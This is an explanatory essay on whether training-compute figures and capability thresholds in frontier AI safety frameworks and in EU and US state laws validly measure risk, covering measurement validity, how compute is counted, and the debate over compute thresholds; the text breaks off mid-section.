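# Do compute figures and capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks measure real risk?

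## What do the published metrics count, and what would make one valid?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy that sets out in advance which properties of its most capable models call for which safeguards or decisions. The frameworks cover a narrow group of extreme dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but the law now partly requires them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and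 describe its thresholds, and it has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

Most frameworks use if-then rules, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical one. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model. In June 2025, as its models approached that level, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security controls.

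Such a rule applies once a model has a given ability, even if nobody has tried to build a weapon. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says this design is especially useful for dangers that have not yet appeared. But the rule then depends entirely on a measurement that a developer takes before any harm occurs, with almost no record of past harm to check it against.

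### What developers publish

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second. Lawmakers rely on it more than the frameworks do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes, for example, that the European Union's AI Act imposes requirements on providers of a class of models that includes any trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

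A *compute-allocation figure* is the share of a company's computing that goes to a given purpose, such as safety research or serving customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measurements for following AI development from outside. Anthropic estimated that in the week of July 13–20, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Both percentages are shares of research compute, which is only part of the company's total computing. Anthropic offers them for public visibility and does not present them as a trigger for safeguards.

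A *capability threshold* is a described ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's survey use them. The descriptions are mostly verbal and depend heavily on phrases such as "significantly help". Each developer has to translate them into tests, and that work is unfinished. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

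All three differ from a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Responsible Scaling* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts thresholds into four types.

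| Type of threshold | What it limits | The Forum's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing used in training | Easy to measure; an imperfect proxy, best kept as an initial filter |
| Capability | What a model can do, absent safeguards | Closer to the hazard than compute; leaves out how people will use the model after release |
| Outcome | Whether a model uniquely enables a scenario that ends in an intolerable result | A possible compromise between compute and risk thresholds |
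| Risk | Likelihood and size of harm | The most direct link to social impact; hard to estimate |

Few developers use risk thresholds, and the Forum's comparison with aviation helps to explain why. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack comparable data and understanding, and their risk estimates remain mostly qualitative. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to comply with such limits, but even advocates of risk thresholds accept the difficulty. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that judgment to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

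### A chain of proxies

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure the one they care about. The metrics in and around the frameworks form a chain of them:

training compute → capability → possible harm → expected harm

Safety frameworks use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and what it can do as a proxy for the harm someone could cause with it. They then use possible harm as a proxy for expected harm, which also depends on how many people try to cause harm and how often they succeed.

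Each of these links can fail independently. Developers have generally made models more capable by using more compute, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms now let developers build high-risk systems with less. A compute threshold may therefore miss a small, dangerous model and flag a large one that has only benign capabilities.

The link from capability to possible harm is harder to inspect. An early version of Anthropic's policy set its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) at passing at least half of a list of tasks, where a pass meant succeeding at least one time in ten. Anyone with the model and the list could check that. IAPS objected that the result is difficult to express as a level of risk to society. The objection applies to any test score, because the share of tasks a model passes does not measure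 how much harm it could do. OpenAI's framework requires a link to harm. Under it, OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only where it can build evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and only where existing tools could not already produce the same outcome. OpenAI is right to require that evaluations track harm, but the requirement does not show that any particular test does so.

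The Forum acknowledges that a dangerous capability does not guarantee harm in the setting where a developer plans to release the model. Two models with identical test scores may have very different consequences if only vetted researchers can use one and anyone can download the other. So after a model crosses a capability threshold, many frameworks add a judgment about whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough for release.

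The closer a metric is to actual harm, the fewer assumptions it relies on, but the harder it is to measure. Developers can count training compute, but estimating expected harm requires predicting how strangers will behave. Capability thresholds fall between the two, which is roughly the Forum's own argument for them.

Compute-allocation figures do not belong on this chain at all. They stand in for effort, and effort in turn stands in for protection.

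### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, and they have terms for the ways these measurements can go wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought those terms to computing. In one of its examples, some American health care programmes offer extra help to patients with complex conditions and want to enrol those with the greatest need. Need is hard to measure, so many of them use software that predicts what each patient's care will cost, and they treat that cost as a measure of need.

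*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. A patient's total medical bills are a reliable measure, because two clerks who add them up should reach the same total.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. The bills do worse on this test because they reflect a patient's access to care as well as their health. A sick person who seldom manages to see a doctor has small bills. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree and that establishing it takes argument as well as statistics.

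*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a measurement forecasts the outcome that matters. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach draw on, compared patients' predicted costs with their actual health. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra help were Black. The model could have forecast the next year's costs very well and still had poor predictive validity, because the outcome that mattered was patients' health.

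Jacobs and Wallach treat predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, concerned more with a measurement's usefulness than its meaning. For risk metrics, it helps to assess usefulness and meaning separately. A test might accurately measure a model's skill in biology but not help predict attacks, if attackers lack laboratories rather than knowledge.

The hospital example also shows that whether a bill is correct is a separate question from whether a correct bill indicates need. Discussions of AI metrics tend to conflate the two. A compute declaration, meaning any statement by a developer of how much computing it used or for what, can be exact and still carry no information about danger. An auditor who confirms the declaration has established only that it is accurate, not that it indicates risk.

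Repetition will not close the gap either. In the simplest model of measurement, each reading equals the true value plus an error:

reading = true value + error

Averaging many readings reduces random errors, which scatter evenly around zero, but not systematic errors, which lean to one side. When the error is systematic, more readings only make a wrong number look more certain. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) accordingly treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Agreement between different instruments can also mislead. Two insurers that both equate cost with need will pick out much the same patients, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. Two AI developers' tests could likewise agree only because they share an assumption.

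Researchers have found that AI tests neglect these standards more often than they meet them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, from leading conferences. About half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because the review reports that when a second reader went through 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, and the tests that companies build for their own thresholds may be better or worse.

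There is little public testing for some of the most serious risks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities and tendencies relevant to the EU's AI Act. Most concerned a model's tendency to make things up or the consistency of its performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Several companies run their own tests for such abilities, so this finding applies only to tests that outsiders can consult. It also illustrates a point in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of its subject.

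### False alarms and misses

A metric that triggers action can produce a *false alarm*, by flagging a harmless model, or a *miss*, by passing a dangerous one. How much either error matters depends on what happens after the model is flagged or passed.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, five are dangerous. A low compute limit flags 30 models, including all five dangerous ones. A higher limit flags 12, including four of the dangerous ones.

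| | False alarms | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit (flags 30) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| High limit (flags 12) | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The high limit makes far fewer errors. But if crossing the limit only leads to closer study, the low limit is better, because its 25 false alarms lead to some unnecessary testing that then clears them, while the one dangerous model that falls below the high limit may never be examined again. If crossing the limit blocks a release, the low limit would keep 25 harmless models from the public, and neither limit looks like a good choice.

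A metric that only triggers closer study doesn't need to be as valid as one that decides a release, because later, better tests correct its false alarms. But those tests won't catch the dangerous models it misses, so a metric that misses them is a poor screen even if it is easy to run.

This reasoning underlies the Forum's view that compute is at best an initial filter, and experts outside the industry broadly share that view. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists in autumn 2024. The participants disagreed about what role compute should play but widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They also favoured different types of threshold for different decisions. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and the researchers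 acknowledge that the questions may have suggested that they are.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability findings both to give early warning and to clear models for release. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", Google examines how close it is to a critical capability level. If the model is "still distant" and the risk remains acceptable, Google may move the alert, so a false alarm does little harm. But the framework also deems any model that has reached none of its capability levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If the assessment is wrong at this point, a dangerous model goes on to release, and monitoring afterwards is the main remaining chance to notice. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, which is tolerable for an alert but more worrying when the finding clears a model for deployment.

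A measure also tends to become less valid once it is used as a target, a principle known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. If a health programme starts paying clinics according to their patients' costs, clinics have a reason to bill more, and costs reflect need even less than before. Schuett and colleagues list the law among the challenges of setting thresholds, and some of their participants said compute limits could be gamed. A developer near such a limit can look for improvements that don't count towards it, and a company that the public judges by its safety share can widen its definition of safety work.

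Developers have an incentive to test less hard for dangerous capabilities, because a low score spares them expense and delay. On ordinary benchmarks they want high scores, and the usual worry is that they train for the test. Experts in the survey warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a capability threshold. Reliability checks would not necessarily expose this, since a weak test run twice can produce the same low score both times.

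## How is a model's training compute counted?

Training compute looks like the easiest of these metrics to get right, because a developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long, how large its model is, and how much text it was trained on. The count is reliable if two people working honestly from the same records would reach the same number. For a single conventional training run, their numbers should be fairly close. They can differ widely for a model that went through several rounds of further training, partly on text that other models wrote, because the two people must first decide which computation counts as part of the model's training.

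### Counting from the model and counting from the machines

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. This "forward pass" takes about two operations per parameter. In training, the software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That gives the usual formula:

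training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Generating text has no backward step, so it takes only about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call the method of estimating training compute from parameters and tokens "architecture-based". They apply it to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

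The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in training. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. In another of the European Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

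The two methods should agree on the same run, but this example suggests they may not. The model has only about 1 billion parameters, so by the architecture formula it would have needed roughly 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The largest token count the Commission gives for any other model on its list is 36 trillion. The chips may have run at well under half speed, or some of the hours may have gone on work that the formula leaves out, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

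Utilisation is usually the least certain number in a hardware count. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes 15% to 35% when it estimates how much compute some Chinese developers used for training. At those rates, the same 370,000 chip-hours would yield between 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Someone inside the company can get a more accurate utilisation figure from its logs.

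Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the parameters used for each token should go into the architecture formula. If a model has 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and uses 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> of them for each token, counting them all inflates the result fivefold. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text, which is why the Commission recommends it only for some large models without a mixture-of-experts design.

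Counts also differ by convention. The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. But chips work faster at lower precision, so anyone counting from the hardware needs to know which precision the developer used to get the peak speed right. Developers also save memory by calculating some intermediate results twice instead of storing them. Providers may leave this extra work out of the count, even though the chips perform it.

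The Commission accepts any method if the provider judges its estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a model whose true count is 10<sup>25</sup>, that allows reports from about 0.77 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Providers must still give the number to two significant figures when they notify the Commission that a model has reached the legal limit.

### What the laws include

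The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A provider can contest this but has to supply the evidence. The Act's recitals include compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run on a broad mass of data), fine-tuning (shorter training for particular purposes) and generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). The European Commission considered a complete list of activities unworkable, so its guidelines give providers a general rule to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

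The European count also continues after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as work on the same model. A model can therefore cross the limit months after the public begins using it. But another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a provider's obligations only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

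California's SB 53 sets its limit ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate limit for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that limit was 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations spent on fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

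New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, and the state changed the act's definition of a covered model within months. The first version also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it also had a cost test of $100 million in compute. The final text uses California's definition instead. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. New York also now defines a "large" frontier developer, which has extra duties, by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends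 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the AI Act in July but did not change the 10<sup>25</sup> presumption. The Commission has the power to change the number, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April. By October, the Commission also had not asked standards bodies for a technical standard on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month.

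The European and American rules treat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same way. The Commission also gives detailed instructions on matters not covered in the American definitions.

| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Included, because it updates the parameters | Included |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Included, even for samples the developer throws away | Not mentioned |
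| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score attempts in reinforcement learning | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Left out | Not mentioned |

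The European Commission's reasoning on discarded work is sensible but hard to apply in borderline cases. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. If it discards the results of a failed synthetic data experiment, it doesn't count the compute, because only people learned from the experiment. A developer that keeps one sample in a thousand must therefore count the whole batch, but may not have to count any of it if it keeps no samples. An abandoned training run would presumably be excluded too, unless the developer reused its parameters in a later model.

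### A worked count

A hypothetical model has 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters, and its developer pre-trains it on 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. An earlier model of the same size generated 10<sup>13</sup> of those tokens. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, and the developer trains it on all of them.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
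|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Generating text for reinforcement learning | 2 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Training on that text | 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) | 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
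| Generating the synthetic pre-training data | 2 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The European presumption applies from pre-training onwards, however the rest of the compute is counted. Under the two American state laws, the result depends on the synthetic data. Without it, the model's total is 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just under their limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, and with it the total is just over. A lawyer could argue that generating the data was part of "the original training run" or that it was a separate activity, and the statutory definition does not clearly rule out either reading. If both states adopted the Commission's rule, the same model could be over or under the limit depending on whether the synthetic data was publicly accessible.

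Better record-keeping would not remove this disagreement. A rule that leaves out synthetic data always lowers the count, which is a systematic error if the data contributed to the model's abilities. The disputed step is about 4% of the total, much smaller than a 30% error margin. With that margin, a count of 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> could be anywhere from 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 12.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the count cannot reliably show which side of a nearby limit a model is on.

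Estimating compute from chip time could push the same model over the limit even with no synthetic data. Chips tend to run far below peak speed when a model generates text, because the model writes each answer one token at a time. Suppose they reach 40% of peak in training and 10% in generation. Generating the text for reinforcement learning would then take slightly more chip time than all the training, though it involves only a fifth of the operations. Applying the 40% figure to every hour would give a total of 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The correct average is about 25%, which gives 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

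The invented model uses about four-fifths of its compute for reinforcement learning. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the share for all post-training work at around 20% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took even that as a sign of change, since developers had until then spent most of their training compute on pre-training. As the share grows, it matters more how people counting compute treat generated text.

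Distillation can produce a much wider gap in counted compute than synthetic data does. Suppose a developer has its finished model generate 10<sup>13</sup> new tokens and trains a model a tenth of the size on them. Generating the tokens takes 0.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and training the small model takes 0.12 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The small model's total is 0.52 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about half the European limit, because the European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent. But the developer could also make the small model by removing most of the parent's parameters and retraining the rest on the same tokens. The Commission tells providers who reuse existing parameters to include the compute that produced them, so the total would be 10.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly twenty times as much, even though the two small models might perform similarly.

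Erben and colleagues concluded that there is no standard way to count compute across different model designs and ways of training. They suggested that developers report figures from both counting methods, partly so that regulators could look for discrepancies. They expected new techniques to keep blurring whatever boundaries regulators draw.

### What developers still publish

Counting compute this way requires access to a developer's records, which outsiders mostly lack. OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. By the time Erben and colleagues were writing, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others had released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. The researchers based much of their guidance on limited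 data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. The EU's notification rule doesn't give the public these figures, because providers send them to the Commission.

Outside estimates generally use the same two formulas, with guesses in place of records. Epoch AI uses a utilisation range of 15% to 35% to convert FLOP into money, and this input alone can change the result by more than a factor of two. Converting chip-hours to FLOP involves the same uncertainty. Doubts about how many chips the developer used, and for how long, add to it. An estimate of 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gives a reasonable idea of scale but can't settle whether the American laws apply.

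Published commentary on those laws supports this. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that no existing model exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> and describes the limit as several orders of magnitude beyond the current generation. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer that covers California's law, counts three models that meet its thresholds for compute and developer revenue, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The Brookings description is hard to reconcile with Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would soon pass 10<sup>25</sup>, which is only one order of magnitude lower. Three is more plausible, but it is still an estimate without the developers' own figures.

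## How well does training compute predict capability and harm?

Knowing exactly how much compute was used to train a model is not enough to tell how capable it is or how much harm people could do with it. Heim and Koessler (2024), the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They defend using it only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Most of the dispute with their critics is about whether compute is good enough for that purpose, and for how long.

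### The case for a first filter

The case starts from scaling laws, which are regularities that appear when researchers train similar models with more and more compute. The models get steadily better at predicting the next piece of an unfamiliar text. Researchers call the prediction error "loss", and it falls roughly like this:

loss ≈ floor + a × C<sup>−b</sup>

Here C is training compute, a and b are constants that researchers fit to past models, and the floor is the loss that no amount of compute removes. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the loss above the floor by about 11%. Even a reduction this small can matter, because models with lower loss tend to do better at mathematics, coding and other skills.

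Heim and Koessler then argue that risk tends to rise with capability, because more capable models can help with more dangerous tasks and more people come to rely on them. The correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are all imperfect, and the imperfections compound. Nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. If the three correlations were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the errors at each link were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.3. Compute would then account for about a tenth of the variation in risk.

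Training compute can be a useful filter even if it correlates only weakly with risk, because it is easy to measure and known early. A developer has to reserve chips and plan the model before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer could deliberately make a strong model do badly on a benchmark, but if it cuts compute to stay under a limit while using the same design and training method, it gets a weaker model.

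Training compute also tracks cost. Assuming a rather low rental price of $1.80 an hour for a leading AI chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10<sup>26</sup> run about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high compute threshold therefore exempts most universities and start-ups. This argument concerns who can afford to comply and doesn't show that small developers' models are safe.

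Other regulators use crude filters in much the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although user numbers do not measure harm. Under Heim and Koessler's proposal, a developer that crossed a compute limit would have to notify the government and test its model, and the required safeguards would depend on the test results. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* likewise advises against using compute limits to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

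Some campaigners want to use compute to limit which models are trained, as well as to select models for testing. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide ceiling on training runs, which modified chips would help to enforce. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot catch dangers that nobody has thought of. But compute must predict risk much more reliably to justify a ceiling than to select models for testing, because nobody can test an untrained model to find out whether it would have been dangerous. The group accepts that better algorithms would soon make any fixed ceiling outdated, and suggests using broad capability tests to reset it.

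### The case against

The fullest critique comes from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab. Her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents much of the same evidence to policymakers and relies heavily on her essay, so the two are closer to one argument than two independent ones. Cohere also has a commercial interest here, since some of the small models that do well in Hooker's essay are its own.

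Hooker claims that bigger models are no longer reliably better. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years.

These comparisons use model size, but the legal limits are set in number of operations. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 176-billion-parameter one if its developer uses 22 times as much text. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, so some of the progress that seems to come from ingenuity may come from added compute.

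Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. That makes compute an adequate filter for finding frontier models but not for finding dangerous ones, because a model can be dangerous without being among the best in the world.

Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict loss, but a regulator wants to know when a model will be able to plan a cyberattack. Some skills, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably with compute, while others have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because someone has to pay to train a model for each data point. Heim and Koessler concede much of this, but answer that a regulator who doesn't know what the largest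 models can do has good reason to examine them, even without a forecast of any particular skill.

That answer works best for models larger than any before them. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, went further and wrote that compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. This matters for safety frameworks because most capability thresholds describe a particular ability.

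The two sides are partly talking about different ranges of compute. Training compute for language models rose by about eight orders of magnitude in a decade, and over that range its effect is clear. But a legal limit has to separate models whose compute may differ by a factor of two or five, and for differences that small, data quality or the training method can easily matter more than compute.

Hooker also objects that no lawmaker explained why the limits should be 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> rather than some other number. Heim and Koessler reply that the numbers make sense relative to the frontier of 2024. The higher limit was just above that frontier and would apply only to models whose abilities nobody had yet seen, while the lower one covered the most advanced models then available. This justification is reasonable, but it stops holding as the frontier moves.

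Hooker also points out that two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. Cohere adds that risk depends on a model's data and the setting where people use it. Nobody in the debate disputes these points. They are a strong argument against using compute to choose safeguards, which Heim and Koessler don't propose, but a much weaker argument against using it to choose which models to test.

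Cohere also worries that developers will keep their compute under the threshold instead of reducing the risk. The reply that less compute means less capability holds only while training methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as natural progress, not as evasion. This distinction hardly matters to a regulator, because the threshold misses a capable model trained below it either way.

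Hooker's proposal is fairly close to Heim and Koessler's. She would have regulators examine the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that could include compute along with other measures. Heim and Koessler also want capability tests, but only for models first selected by compute. The two proposals differ mainly on whether compute alone should decide which models get tested.

### Four things that weaken the link

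Nobody knows exactly how much compute developers save through algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. Erben and colleagues say that measuring the effect at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The effect was clear enough by 2025 that Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its test scores, because newer methods would have made the estimate too high.

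Leading developers have mostly put the savings from efficiency into larger models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Efficiency therefore matters most for developers with smaller budgets, who gain abilities that only the leaders had before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with openly downloadable weights, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Epoch AI gave no training compute for GLM-5.3, so efficiency may explain only part of that short lag.

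Distillation, or training on synthetic data from a stronger model, can pass on some of that model's skills without the compute that produced them, and the gain on a narrow task can be large. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 45% on a standard set of mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised its score to 68% and took about 2% as much compute as its original training. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%.

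Small models still seem less flexible than large ones across subjects. This is somewhat reassuring if causing serious harm requires broad competence, but much less so if one narrow skill is enough.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and they advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the upper end of that range is past the American limit.

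Post-training then improved the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 far more than its share of the compute, about 20%, would suggest. Erben and colleagues dropped the 2024 advice and recommended counting all compute used to directly update the model's parameters. This makes the count more complete, but it combines operations that may improve capability by very different amounts for the same compute. In the extreme case they describe, developers stop enlarging their base models and keep improving them through post-training that uses little compute, so capability rises while total compute barely changes. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but wrote that it would invalidate compute-based governance entirely.

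Training compute does not include the computing done when a model is used. A user can let a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose it succeeds on 2% of independent attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such techniques among the things that current limits do not capture.

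In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Users can improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute by giving it more information. Hooker notes that someone could paste sensitive biological data into a model's input.

Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to leave the ranking of models mostly intact, partly because some improvements work better on larger models. They suggested that regulators allow a roughly tenfold margin for future improvements. That margin would cover only part of the 5- to 20-fold range.

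### How a fixed limit ages

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, then after t years it is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ f<sup>t</sup>

Bertuzzi points out that the European limit dates from 2023. The table follows a capability that needed exactly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that year. The yearly factors are assumptions, because nobody has a firm figure for frontier models.

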